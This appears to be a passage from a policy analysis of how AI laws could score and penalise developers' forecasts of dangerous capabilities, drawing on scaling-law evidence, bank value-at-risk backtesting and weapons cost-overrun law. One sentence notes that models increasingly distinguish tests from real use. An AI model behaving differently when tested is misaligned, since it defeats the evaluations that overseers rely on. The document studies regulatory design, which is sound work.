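The closest recent work on AI regulation, *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026), also uses a menu. It describes a hypothetical regulator that charges AI providers a fee to enter the market and offers them a choice of licences. Each licence caps the price a provider may charge, based on how its system performs on tests. If the regulator chooses the licences well, a provider that knows its system breaks the rules expects to earn less than the fee and stays out, while compliant providers still make a profit.

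Singh and colleagues prove that rules can reward honest forecasting only if a random mixture of non-compliant systems is always non-compliant too. Otherwise a provider could combine two non-compliant systems into one that passes. Suppose a rule requires a system to refuse more than 75% of dangerous requests about hacking and more than 75% about biological weapons. One system refuses 100% and 60%, and another refuses 60% and 100%. Each fails, but a provider that randomly sends half of its requests to each would score 80% on both tests. The regulator can prevent this by banning all such mixtures, but that would also exclude some honest providers whose results look the same.

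That is a useful warning for laws with separate thresholds for several dangers. However, the scheme applies to existing systems, not to forecasts about systems a developer has yet to train. It also assumes that providers know how their systems will perform, but forecasts matter because nobody knows this before training.

### Developers can change the outcome

The developer builds the model as well as forecasting whether it will cross the threshold, so it can influence the outcome. The discussion so far has left this out. Boutilier notes that Shi, Conitzer and Guo (2009) studied experts who can act, after reporting, to change the odds of what they predicted. Researchers had long overlooked the problem because they assumed that the forecaster can't influence the event. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) traces this assumption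 to McCarthy, who made it explicitly in 1956.

With a quadratic fine and *k* at $100 million, a developer that has declared 10% owes $81 million if its model crosses the threshold and $1 million if it doesn't. Staying below the threshold saves it $80 million, which could usefully encourage it to drop some hacking data from the training plan but could also tempt it to interfere with the tests. A developer that has declared 90% owes $81 million if its model stays below the threshold and $1 million if it crosses, so the law would reward it for making the model more dangerous.

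A legislature could fix this by adding a flat $100 million charge for every crossing. The developer that declared 90% would then owe $101 million for crossing and $81 million for staying below. The extra charge wouldn't affect what developers declare, because it would be the same for every forecast. But it would give them another reason to hide a crossing, so the tester would have to be independent.

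A forecast can also change the outcome without any bad intent. Suppose a run has a 40% chance of crossing the capability threshold, but managers scale it back in response to a high forecast, so that each percentage point declared lowers the real chance by half a point. Declaring 40% would then cut the real chance to 20%. The only forecast that stays accurate once declared is about 27%, which Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) call a fixed point in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*. The Brier score favors a higher forecast than this, because a higher declaration makes the outcome easier to predict. The developer would score best by declaring about 33%, which would lower the real chance to about 24%.

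Oesterheld and colleagues show that for yes-or-no questions, if the forecast has limited influence on the outcome, other scoring rules can bring the highest-scoring forecast as close to a fixed point as the designer likes. This is impossible with more than two outcomes. A law would therefore do better to require a forecast of whether an AI model will cross one threshold than of which of three risk levels it will reach. In *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, Chan (2022) also finds that ordinary proper scoring rules fail to deter manipulation, and constructs a simple class of rules that deter it in a theoretical model with audits.

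### When the forecast decides which run goes ahead

The regulator can also deal with a developer's influence by asking for a separate forecast for each plan, such as 40% with the hacking data and 15% without it. It then scores only the forecast for the plan the developer carries out. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules* studies such rules. They stop being reliable if the forecasts also determine which plan goes ahead.

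*General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis* (2012) explains that when a decision-maker uses forecasts to choose among options, an ordinary proper scoring rule no longer makes honest forecasting the best strategy, because only the chosen option produces a result to score. Othman and Sandholm analysed this problem in 2010, and Chen and Kash extended their work a year later.

For example, an outside expert might believe that plan A has a 50% chance of producing a dangerous model and plan B a 90% chance. The regulator will approve whichever plan gets the lower forecast. With *k* at $100 million, an expert who reports both forecasts honestly expects to pay $25 million, because the regulator approves plan A. If the expert instead declares 95% for plan A, the regulator approves plan B, and the expert's honest 90% forecast for that plan costs $9 million on average. Under this scoring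 rule, the expert expects to save $16 million by steering the regulator to the more dangerous plan, because its outcome is easier to predict.

In theory, the regulator can remove the expert's incentive to steer its choice by approving the other plan at random, say once in 100 decisions, and multiplying the fine by 100 when it does. Each forecast then counts equally on average, so the expert gains nothing by influencing which plan is chosen. But the regulator would sometimes have to deliberately allow a run it thinks is more dangerous, which no AI regulator should do.

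The problem is smaller if a high forecast triggers safeguards instead of stopping the run, because the developer then trains the model whatever the forecast, and someone can test whether it crossed the threshold. If a high forecast bans the run, only forecasts low enough to win approval can be checked against results.

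## Are capability forecasts accurate enough to carry legal consequences?

Even under a penalty formula that makes honest forecasting the best strategy, an honest developer loses money when its forecast is wrong, so the fairness of any penalty depends on how often careful forecasts fail. Developers can forecast quite accurately how well a planned model will predict text, as long as their methods stay the same. Forecasts of test scores are much rougher, with typical errors of 8 to 20 percentage points in one careful comparison. Nobody has published an error rate for the forecasts that matter most to the law, those of dangerous abilities in real use.

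### Forecasting pre-training loss

Pre-training loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". A tester gives the model the first three words and looks up the probability it assigns to "chocolate". If the probability is 50%, the loss for that word is −ln(0.5), or 0.69. If it is 25%, the loss is 1.39. The tester repeats this for every word, or piece of a word, in a large body of text and averages the results.

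To forecast the loss of a large model, engineers train a family of small ones and fit a curve known as a scaling law. A common form is:

*L*(*C*) = *E* + *A* × *C*^(−α)

Here *C* is training compute and *E* is the loss that no amount of compute can remove. The engineers estimate *E*, *A* and α from the small models. Suppose *E* is 0.5 and the removable part of the loss is 0.8 at 10²² FLOP, shrinking by 20% with every tenfold increase in compute. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP is four tenfold increases larger, so the forecast is 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.8⁴ = 0.83. If the removable part actually shrinks by 25% with each increase, the loss will be 0.75.

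OpenAI accurately forecast GPT-4's loss with this method. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, also describes loss as a useful way to forecast how strong a model will be after pre-training. Kaplan is Anthropic's chief science officer, so the company probably plans its own runs this way. But the method assumes the large model is a scaled-up version of the small ones, so a developer that changes its algorithm or data after the small experiments has to run them again.

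Loss also leaves out everything that happens after pre-training. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of that 22-point gain came from reinforcement learning, a form of post-training that rewards a model for completing tasks. For comparison, the best score on Epoch AI's capability index rose by about 11 points between April 2025 and March 2026. A developer could therefore forecast a model's loss perfectly and still misjudge its abilities by more than a year's progress.

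A legal threshold based on loss could also be manipulated. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) point out that a model that never produces the letter Z would have infinite loss, because it gives that letter zero probability, but could still be extremely capable. An auditor would spot that trick, but there are probably subtler ones.

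### Forecasting test scores from smaller models

Developers can try to convert a forecast of loss into a forecast of a test score. They give the small models the test, fit a second curve that relates score to loss, and extend it to the loss they expect from the large model.

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study to check how often such curves fit. Scores improved smoothly and predictably on only 18 of them (39%). On some of the others, scores fell as the models got better at predicting text. On the rest, they rose and then fell, varied too much to show a pattern, or stayed flat before rising suddenly.

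Minor choices in a study's design could change its result. Lourie and colleagues compared two studies that shared ten tasks, and found that performance on a common-sense quiz followed a clean trend in one study but rose and fell in the other. The studies differed in details such as the number of answer choices. Changing the text used to measure loss could even reverse which training data appeared to produce better models.

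The 39% figure comes from research models and doesn't measure how often frontier developers' forecasts succeed. A developer that has tested many generations of its own models can probably choose tasks and settings that scale more predictably. Lourie and colleagues also say better techniques may overcome the difficulties. Still, a regulator shouldn't accept a forecast just because a curve fits the small models well, since the curve may change shape at larger scales.

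Capability forecasting had improved only partly by August 2026. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reports that attempts to forecast test scores have had mixed results, because errors build up across several stages of training and many tests. It also highlights the more encouraging finding that models with the same loss have similar abilities even if they differ in size and design, provided their pre-training data is the same. That condition is a serious limitation, because better data is one of the main ways to improve a model.

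In 2022, researchers reported many abilities that appeared suddenly as models grew. Others replied a year later that some of these jumps came from how the tests were scored. Suppose a cyberattack takes ten steps and fails if any step fails. As a model's success rate on each step rises from 70% to 80% to 90%, its chance of completing the attack rises from 3% to 11% to 35%. The success rate per step is easier to forecast, but completed attacks are what matter legally, so legal rules have to account for the jump. Some jumps also remain under every scoring method researchers have tried.

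### Extending the trend in published models

A regulator or outside expert without access to small-scale experiments can forecast a new model's scores by extending the trend in published models' scores. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) compares six ways of doing this. Two predict a test score directly from a model's compute or release date. The other four first predict a general measure of ability, either users' ratings of rival models' answers or a summary of scores on other tests, and then convert it into the test score.

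Pimpale and colleagues backtested each method, which means that they fitted it to older models and checked its forecasts for newer ones. They used 38 models and six tests of knowledge, reasoning and following instructions. The typical errors for the best models of the day, in percentage points, were:

| General measure predicted first | Starting from compute | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
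| None | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Users' ratings | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Summary of other test scores | 10.5 | 8.2 |

Forecasts based on release date were more accurate overall, perhaps because release date reflects improvements in algorithms as well as growth in compute. These errors are uncertain because few of the models were the best available at the time, and none of the six tests measured hacking.

Errors of this size matter a great deal when a forecast is near a threshold. On the earlier hypothetical hacking test, where a score of 70 triggers safeguards, a developer might honestly forecast 60. If errors follow a normal distribution, the model has an 11% chance of reaching 70 when the typical error is 8.2 points, and a 31% chance when it is 19.7 points. Under a law that requires safeguards once that chance reaches 20%, the developer could avoid them by exaggerating the accuracy of its method while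 still forecasting 60.

The way testers set up a model can matter more than the forecasting method. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of the problems in SWE-Bench Verified, a test of software repair, with a simple set-up and 62.2% with the best publicly known one. This 29-point difference is larger than any error in the table. Pimpale and colleagues therefore gave two forecasts for January 2026, 54% with a simple set-up and 87% with a strong one. They warned that both might be too low because their method didn't account for models that use more computing power to think before answering.

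Some abilities have no maximum score, so a forecaster who gets the growth rate wrong can miss by a large factor. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures the length of tasks a model can complete half the time, where length is the time a skilled person needs. According to *METR Time Horizons*, METR used to estimate that this length doubled every seven months, but among models released in 2024 and 2025 it doubled about every 3.5 months. Over a year, the length would grow 3.3-fold at the old rate and about tenfold at the new one, so a forecaster who kept the old rate would have guessed about three times too low.

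The result is also hard to measure. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data and found that the doubling time barely changed under different assumptions. But the figure for an individual model could be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3 if the people who set the comparison times were unusually fast or slow. A developer's forecast may therefore be accurate even if it differs from the measured figure by a factor of two.

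### Forecasting dangerous abilities in use

A model that does well on a hacking test may still fail against a real company with working defences, and a model that answers biology questions may or may not help a novice make a weapon. To forecast these abilities, a developer has to predict the test score and then judge what it means in practice, and no scaling law covers that judgement.

There is often no agreed outcome to compare the forecast with. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices trying to develop biological weapons. If testers can't settle this by testing the finished model, nobody can say whether an earlier forecast of "no" was right. The problem may be getting worse, since models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues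 also warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure.

Hacking is the best case for accurate forecasts, because testers can see whether an attack works. In June 2026 Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence on Claude Mythos Preview in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* and found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of trend. Epoch AI was unsure how much better the model was in practice at finding flaws. A forecaster who followed the trend would have expected a model this good at exploiting flaws around November, not in April. A developer relying on that forecast might have saved its strictest security for the next model.

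One strikingly wrong forecast doesn't show how often such forecasts fail, because reviewers are much more likely to study a model that beats expectations than one that turns out as weak as expected.

### The acceleration of 2026

In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's record of pre-training loss going back to GPT-3.5. He proposed using pre-training loss to compare developers and inform shared safety standards (*Perplexity and Intelligence*, 2026). The record contains the clearest recent example of a broken trend.

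Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the losses of OpenAI's models on code from the company's own systems. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since then, or 7.1 times as fast. The multiple depends on how one draws the lines, and METR's range is roughly four to ten, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

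A forecaster who extended the old line from February to November would have expected the loss to fall by less than 0.02, but the new line fell by about 0.12. That error of 0.10 is larger than the difference between GPT-3.5 (about 0.99) and GPT-4 (about 0.91) reported in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026).

OpenAI's engineers may still have predicted each model's loss closely by applying scaling laws to small experiments. The company published the losses its models reached, but not the losses it had forecast. The failure of the method available to outsiders is a reason to doubt official forecasts based only on public trends. And a developer that defends a low forecast by pointing to the industry trend may be ignoring better evidence in its own files.

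There are less dramatic explanations for the break. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI failed to scale up pre-training for two years and then applied two years of research at once. If so, much of the sudden progress was catching up, and staff who knew about the stalled research could have predicted it. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) mentions a concern that the curve's shape is a measurement artefact, though he doubts it. Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less clear.

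Broad measures of capability did not speed up at the same time. Techkoll reports that METR's researchers suggest models also differ in how well they use extra text to reason before answering. Improvements in this can raise test scores while loss stays the same. From GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, OpenAI's loss hardly changed while its models became far more capable, so a capability forecast based on loss would have been too low. In 2026, such a forecast might have been too high, because it would have included a sharp acceleration that the indexes don't show.

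Progress in capabilities had sped up earlier, when developers introduced models that reason at length. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures and tested how well each predicted later results. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, and reasoning models improved roughly two to three times as fast as other models. But several curves fitted about equally well, so Epoch AI could not settle on a growth rate. The three measures that showed acceleration concentrate on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. The fourth, which gives models only five attempts at unusual coding problems and no outside tools, showed no acceleration.

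A company's own trend can also change at a different time from the industry's. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread begun in 2024, nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. An Anthropic forecaster who extended the company's own trend in mid-2025 would have guessed too low, and one who assumed in mid-2024 that Anthropic would immediately match OpenAI's acceleration would have guessed too high.

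Forecasts based on compute have a similar weakness. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, each took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. Anyone who assumed that leading models need more compute than that would have underestimated these models.

### How forecasting surveys did

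The AI Futures Project's 2025 survey is the best public record of people forecasting AI progress. According to Eli, the median forecast was about right on benchmarks overall, too low on company revenue and too high on how much the public would care about AI. Scores on Cybench, a test of hacking, rose faster than the median forecaster expected. Three members of the project's staff ranked in the top 41 of 413 participants, but their worst forecasts included overestimates of AI performance on software repair and AI research tasks.

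These results are mildly encouraging, although a median across hundreds of people is more accurate than most of the individual forecasts behind it. The questions are also about the best model from any company by the end of the year, so a forecast can still be right if one company disappoints and another does unusually well. A legal forecast concerns a single company's next model, so errors have less chance to cancel out. The 2026 survey covers the whole year, so its organisers can't yet produce final scores.

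Longer-range forecasts have done worse in at least one important case. In a 2025 survey of more than 300 experts, the median respondent gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would substantially help solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a famous set of unsolved mathematical questions. AI did so in 2026. The median forecast favored the correct outcome and has a respectable Brier score of 0.16. But a quarter of the experts gave 30% or less, which earns a worse score of at least 0.49, and the early date suggests that most of the experts surveyed expected slower progress.

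AI forecasts have been both too high and too low, but the errors that matter most for safety were usually underestimates. Forecasters also tend to be wrong at the same time, because many rely on the same trends.

### How often an honest forecast would be wrong

Suppose a developer estimates a model's score honestly, and the errors in its estimates follow a normal distribution centered on zero. The chance that the model crosses the threshold then depends only on how many standard deviations the estimate is above or below the threshold. If *m* is the estimate, *T* the threshold and *s* the standard deviation of the errors, the chance is 1 − Φ((*T* − *m*)/*s*), where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard normal distribution below *x*.

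The normal distribution has no room for events like the acceleration of 2026. One way to allow for them is to assume that one run in ten benefits from a new technique that adds two standard deviations to the result. The one in ten is only an illustration, but it shows how much an occasional break can matter:

| Distance from estimate to threshold | Honest "below" forecasts that are wrong | With occasional breaks |
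|---|---|---|
| 0.5 standard deviations | 31% | 37% |
| 1 | 16% | 23% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 7% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.7% |

Breaks barely change the error rate of a forecast close to the threshold, because such a forecast was already likely to fail. They triple the error rate when the forecast is two standard deviations from the threshold, and raise it more than tenfold at three. A developer that says its model will almost certainly be safe is therefore relying mainly on the assumption that no break will occur.

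If the threshold is 70 and the typical error is 8.2 points, a developer's estimate must be about 54 or lower to fall two standard deviations below the threshold. If the typical error is 19.7 points, the estimate must be about 31 or lower. Developers of weak models can easily meet that standard, but a frontier developer whose last model scored 50 and whose models improve by 5 to 15 points each time usually can't.

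### What fines, perjury and disclosure require

How accurate capability forecasts need to be depends on their legal purpose. They need hardly any accuracy to support a duty to file them, because a developer complies by filing its honest opinion and the reasons for it.

A rule that uses forecasts to decide who needs safeguards requires more. It can work without anyone proving a forecast right or wrong, but it should sort models better than a compute threshold would. Pimpale and colleagues give some support for this, since most of their methods that started from release dates beat those that started from compute. The rule should also account for uncertainty, as a trigger that requires safeguards at a 20% chance of reaching the capability threshold does. Under that trigger, a developer must adopt safeguards if its estimate is no more than 0.84 standard deviations below the threshold. The trigger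 therefore covers more developers when forecasts are less accurate. On the hacking test, it applies to estimates above about 63 if the typical error is 8.2 points, and above about 53 if it is 19.7.

An automatic fine for every miss requires the most accurate forecasts, because it penalises honest errors. If the fine applied to misses of more than one standard deviation, honest developers would be fined on about 16% of runs, which few people would defend. A $50 million fine would then cost them an average of $8 million per run. At two standard deviations, the average would fall to about $1.1 million, or $3.5 million with occasional breaks.

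Most fines require proof of fault. In an American civil case, the government normally has to show that its claim is more likely true than not. For perjury, prosecutors must prove beyond reasonable doubt that the developer lied. That standard has no official percentage, but people who put a number on it usually choose 90% or more.

A miss alone rarely proves that much. Suppose one developer in ten shades its forecast, and those developers really expect their models to land exactly on the threshold. Everyone else is honest. This table gives the chance that a developer whose model crosses the threshold had shaded its forecast:

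| Distance from declared estimate to threshold | Normal errors | With occasional breaks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 standard deviation | 26% | 21% |
| 2 | 71% | 46% |
| 3 | 98% | 78% |

If forecast errors were reliably normally distributed, a miss of at least two standard deviations would be enough for a civil case, and a miss of at least three might be enough for a criminal one. With occasional breaks, a two-deviation miss falls short of the civil standard and a three-deviation miss falls well short of the criminal one. The strength of the evidence also depends on the share of developers that shade their forecasts, which nobody knows. If one in a hundred did, a miss of at least two standard deviations would mean only an 18% chance that the developer had shaded its forecast, even with normal errors.

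Courts are also wary of finding someone liable on statistics alone, and these figures leave out careless forecasts, which could account for many of the misses. A large miss is best used as a legal reason to examine the developer's files. A legislature that wants to base penalties on the miss itself would need to know how large ordinary forecasting error is and allow for it.

### The data that would settle the matter

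Developers probably already have most of the evidence needed to judge how accurate their forecasts are. Before a large training run, they forecast its loss, and usually some test scores, to decide whether the run is worth the money. A regulator could ask each frontier developer for the forecasts behind its last five large runs, along with the results. Developers could not have skewed these past forecasts with a forecasting law in mind, but they might hand over only the flattering ones. Dated planning documents would help the regulator catch that.

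OpenAI could make its published record much more useful by adding the loss it expected from each model before training. Raschka would also like to see the losses plotted against training compute. That would help distinguish gains due to larger runs, which a developer plans in advance, from gains due to better methods, which are harder to foresee.

Secrecy is the main obstacle to checking how accurate past forecasts were. When METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The company said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers. Publishing past forecasts would raise the same concern, but a regulator could choose to publish only the forecasting errors, without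 the scores or methods behind them.

Twenty independent forecasts of the same kind would be enough to estimate the typical error to within about a third. Four or five developers could produce that many in a few years, even if they had kept no old records. Rare, large errors are much harder to measure. It would take more than 100 independent forecasts to tell whether honest forecasts miss by a large margin 2.3% of the time or 7%, and forecasting methods would have changed by then. Legislators will therefore have to decide how much to allow for broken trends before anyone can measure how common they are.

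Forecasts of dangerous abilities in use can't yet be checked because outcome data are missing. Before each uplift trial or realistic hacking exercise, the developer, the testers and some outside experts could each write down the result they expect. This would add almost nothing to the cost of the trial and would provide the first real evidence of whether anyone can predict the abilities these laws are meant to control.

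## How penalties could fit the size of a miss

A legislature that knows roughly how far honest forecasts go wrong can write penalties that ignore ordinary errors and grow with larger ones. It also has to decide whether to penalise every large miss or only those caused by carelessness or deceit. Penalising every large miss avoids an inquiry into what the developer knew, but it also punishes developers who were merely unlucky, and sparing them requires an investigation each time. A legislature can also combine the two approaches by making every developer pay to put its miss right and fining only those at fault. Tax law does something similar when a company with good documentation owes the missing tax but no penalty.

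A flat fine punishes a one-point miss as much as a thirty-point miss. A graduated penalty can instead start with a tolerance band, a range of error that carries no fine. On the hypothetical hacking test, where a score of 70 calls for $30 million of early safeguards, suppose the typical error is 8 points. A band of 8 points would spare 84% of honest forecasts, and a band of 16 points would spare 98%. But a wider band would also give developers more room to deliberately understate their forecasts without being fined.

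The legislature must also decide whether to penalize a single miss or only a pattern of misses, and whether the penalty should be a fine or closer supervision. Bank regulators faced all these choices in the 1990s, and their approach is the closest working model.

### The Basel rules for banks' loss forecasts

The Basel Committee, where bank supervisors from the major economies agree on common standards, wrote the rules for checking banks' daily loss forecasts, known as value-at-risk. Each forecast is a loss that the bank should exceed on only one trading day in 100. Supervisors count the days when the bank loses more than the forecast, called exceptions, over 250 trading days, or about a year. An accurate model produces 2.5 exceptions on average.

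The count sets the multiplier applied to the capital that the bank's model requires. The current multipliers come from the Basel Committee's *Internal models approach*, and the chances in the last column come from the Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach*.

| Exceptions in 250 days | Multiplier | Increase over the minimum | Chance that an accurate model has this many or more |
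|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | 1.50 | None | 100% |
| 5 | 1.70 | 13% | 10.8% |
| 6 | 1.76 | 17% | 4.1% |
| 7 | 1.83 | 22% | 1.4% |
| 8 | 1.88 | 25% | 0.4% |
| 9 | 1.92 | 28% | 0.1% |
| 10 or more | 2.00 | 33% | 0.03% |

About one accurate model in nine therefore triggers an increase in any given year. Some bad models also trigger no increase. A model whose forecasts cover only 98% of days, rather than 99%, has four or fewer exceptions 44% of the time, and one that covers 97% does so 13% of the time. The Committee found no single cut-off that would catch all the bad models without penalizing accurate ones, so it chose penalties that rise in steps. The maximum applies only when bad luck is a very implausible explanation.

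The Committee sized the steps to correct the forecast. Five exceptions in 250 days suggest that a model covers 98% of days. If trading results follow a normal distribution, raising that model's forecasts by about 14% would restore 99% coverage. The increase for five exceptions is 13%, so the bank ends up with roughly the capital that an accurate forecast would have required.

Penalties can also depend on fault. In the Basel Committee's *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996), which set out the original rules, the Committee wrote that it had "no interest in penalising banks solely for bad luck". A bank with five to nine exceptions could avoid the increase if it proved that its model was sound. Supervisors would treat a basic mistake, such as an overseas office misreporting its positions, as more serious than an imprecise model. They would not treat an unexpected burst of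 market volatility as proof of a bad model. They would also be more concerned by a loss far above the forecast than by one just above it. From ten exceptions the increase was automatic, except in extraordinary circumstances such as a sudden change in market behaviour that produced many exceptions at once. The current rules are firmer about five to nine exceptions, although the Committee still advises supervisors to hear the bank's evidence before acting.

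A bank can also lose permission to use its own model. If a single trading desk has more than 12 exceptions in a year, the bank must calculate that desk's capital with a standard formula. Supervisors can reject a bank's whole model, and that power is important because the multiplier is a weak deterrent against a big lie. Begley and colleagues explain that under the earlier rules, the capital charge was the bank's own estimate times a multiplier between 3 and 4. A bank that reported half its true risk would have needed a third less capital than an honest one, even at the maximum multiplier (0.5 × 4 = 2, against 3).

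The steps also get smaller after the first. The fifth exception raises required capital by 13%, but each later one adds only three to five percentage points. That may help explain why banks just above the five-exception line went on to have so many more exceptions than banks just below it.

A frontier developer trains too few models for a count like this. If it declared a 10% chance of a crossing for each of ten independent runs, a rule triggered by three or more crossings would be about as reliable as the Basel test, but at two large runs a year, ten runs would take five years. AI regulators would therefore have to respond to single misses, and rely more than bank supervisors do on the size of the miss and the developer's records.

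### Banks that overstated their risks

Many banks forecast larger losses than they should have. Berkowitz and O'Brien (2001), in *How Accurate are Value-at-Risk Models at Commercial Banks?*, studied six large American banks, mostly from January 1998 to March 2000. The banks' losses exceeded their forecasts 16 times in total, compared with the roughly 36 times expected from accurate forecasts. At four of the banks, the average forecast ranged from 1.6 to more than 3 times the loss it was supposed to predict.

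The Canadian figures are more extreme. In *Do banks overstate their Value-at-Risk?*, Perignon, Deng and Wang (2008) found two exceptions in 7,354 trading days at the six largest Canadian banks; accurate forecasts would have produced 74. They estimate that the banks overstated their risk by 19% to 79%.

The penalties may be only part of the reason banks overstated their risk. Manganelli (2001), in *Comments on "How Accurate are Value-at-Risk Models at Commercial Banks?"*, lists the supervisor's "asymmetric penalties" among the causes. But Berkowitz and O'Brien point to ordinary modelling practices. For example, banks left fee income out of their forecasts and added up the risks of different businesses as though all of them would lose money on the same day. Perignon and colleagues blame similar errors, along with extreme caution.

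The modelling explanation fits the arithmetic better. Under the Basel steps, an accurate forecaster's required capital rises by only about 1.7% on average. A bank that overstates its risk by 19% to avoid this holds far more extra capital than it saves. Banks might still overstate to avoid a supervisor's attention or bad publicity. These studies therefore show that forecasters who face penalties for understating risk can overstate it heavily, but not that the penalties cause them to.

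High forecasts didn't protect the banks when markets changed. Of the 16 American exceptions, 14 fell between August and October 1998, after Russia defaulted on its debt. At two banks, the average excess loss roughly matched or exceeded the average forecast. *An Evaluation of Bank VaR Measures for Market Risk* (O'Brien and Szerszen, 2014) found the same pattern a decade later, with very cautious forecasts before the financial crisis and clusters of exceptions during it. An AI developer's declared scores could likewise be comfortably high for years and then far too low when a new training method arrives.

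### Cancelling weapons programmes that cost too much

The Nunn-McCurdy Act of 1982 sets graduated consequences for missing another kind of forecast, the estimated cost of a major American weapon. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Nunn-McCurdy Act*, a breach is "significant" when the cost per unit rises at least 15% above the current estimate or 30% above the original one, and the Defense Department must then notify Congress. The breach becomes "critical" when the cost reaches 25% above the current estimate or 50% above the original, and since 2009 the law has presumed that the programme will end.

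The defense secretary can rescue a programme by certifying that it is essential to national security, that the new cost estimate is reasonable, that the programme matters more than the programmes losing funding to pay for it, and that its managers can control further costs. The department must also find the root cause, restructure the programme and approve it again before it can proceed normally.

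Cancellation is rare. There were 24 critical breaches from 2007 to 2015, and the Congressional Research Service links three cancellations to them, or one in eight. Two were helicopters and one was a military radio. In 2024 the Sentinel nuclear missile had a critical breach after its cost rose by 81%, and the secretary certified it. POGO, a group that campaigns against government waste, calls the process a "box-checking exercise" in *Amend Nunn-McCurdy Act to Improve Defense Acquisition Oversight*. That is a little unfair, since the department also withdrew Sentinel's approval, and the restructuring gave the Air Force a chance to fix basic design problems, according to GAO's *Intercontinental Ballistic Missile Modernization Faces Critical Risks and Opportunities* (2026).

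Nunn-McCurdy breaches fell from about 5.7 a year in the 13 years from 1997 to 2.4 a year in the decade from 2012 (Congressional Research Service's *DOD Cost Overruns and The Nunn-McCurdy Act* (2025)). Few analysts credit the act for the decline. Better cost estimates, tighter budgets and fewer new programmes may all have contributed.

At first the law compared costs only with the latest estimate, so the department could avoid a breach by updating the estimate. In 2006 Congress added a comparison with the original estimate, and 11 more programmes turned out to be in breach. An AI law that lets developers revise forecasts during training should keep the first forecast on record and measure misses against both the first and the latest.

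The measure can also change for reasons unrelated to the forecast. The department once nearly halved an order for small bombs. Although the price of each bomb fell slightly, the development costs were spread over fewer bombs, so the cost per unit rose 17%, enough for a significant breach. A capability score could similarly jump if testers gave a model better tools than the developer had assumed in its forecast.

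### A schedule for the example run

For the example run, the law might ask the developer to declare an estimated score on the hacking test. With a typical error of 8 points, an honest estimate of 68 means a 40% chance of reaching the threshold of 70. If the developer declares 63 instead, the implied chance falls to 19%, just low enough to avoid the $30 million of early safeguards.

The charges below apply only to developers that skipped those safeguards. The figures are illustrative.

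| Test score exceeds declared score by | Charge | Supervision |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 8 points | None | None |
| 8 to 16 points | $30 million | The developer explains the miss in writing |
| 16 to 24 points | $100 million | An outside reviewer checks its next two forecasts |
| More than 24 points | $300 million | For three years, it can't use its own forecasts to avoid safeguards |

A developer whose model crosses the threshold must also buy the missing safeguards, however small the miss. As under the Basel rules, the burden of proof is on the forecaster. The regulator waives the charge if the developer shows that it ran the required experiments and declared what they implied. A developer proven to have lied pays a further $150 million, the most that SB 1047 would have allowed for a repeat violation on this run.

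Suppose three developers each declare a forecast of 63. The honest developer correctly expects 63. The careless developer also expects 63, but would have expected 68 if it had run the usual experiments. The shading developer privately expects 68. Suppose also that reviewers excuse 80% of the honest developer's misses, none of the careless developer's, and 30% of the shading developer's, because some of its misleading files look complete.

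| Developer | Chance of a miss above 8 points | Average charge before waivers | Average charge after waivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 16% | $6.6 million | $1.3 million |
| Careless | 35% | $18.3 million | $18.3 million |
| Shading | 35% | $18.3 million | $12.8 million |

A developer that shades its forecast still saves $18 million on average by postponing the safeguards, and penalties under the schedule offset $12.8 million of that. The $150 million fine offsets the remaining $5.2 million if investigators can prove a lie in about one in ten of that developer's misses above 8 points. A $50 million fine on its own would have had to be imposed in at least 90% of crossings to offset the same saving from postponement.

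Developers gain nothing from carelessness, which matters if most low forecasts come from neglect. A developer that avoids experiments that might give alarming results can't use its ignorance as a defence, because it loses the waiver by not running them.

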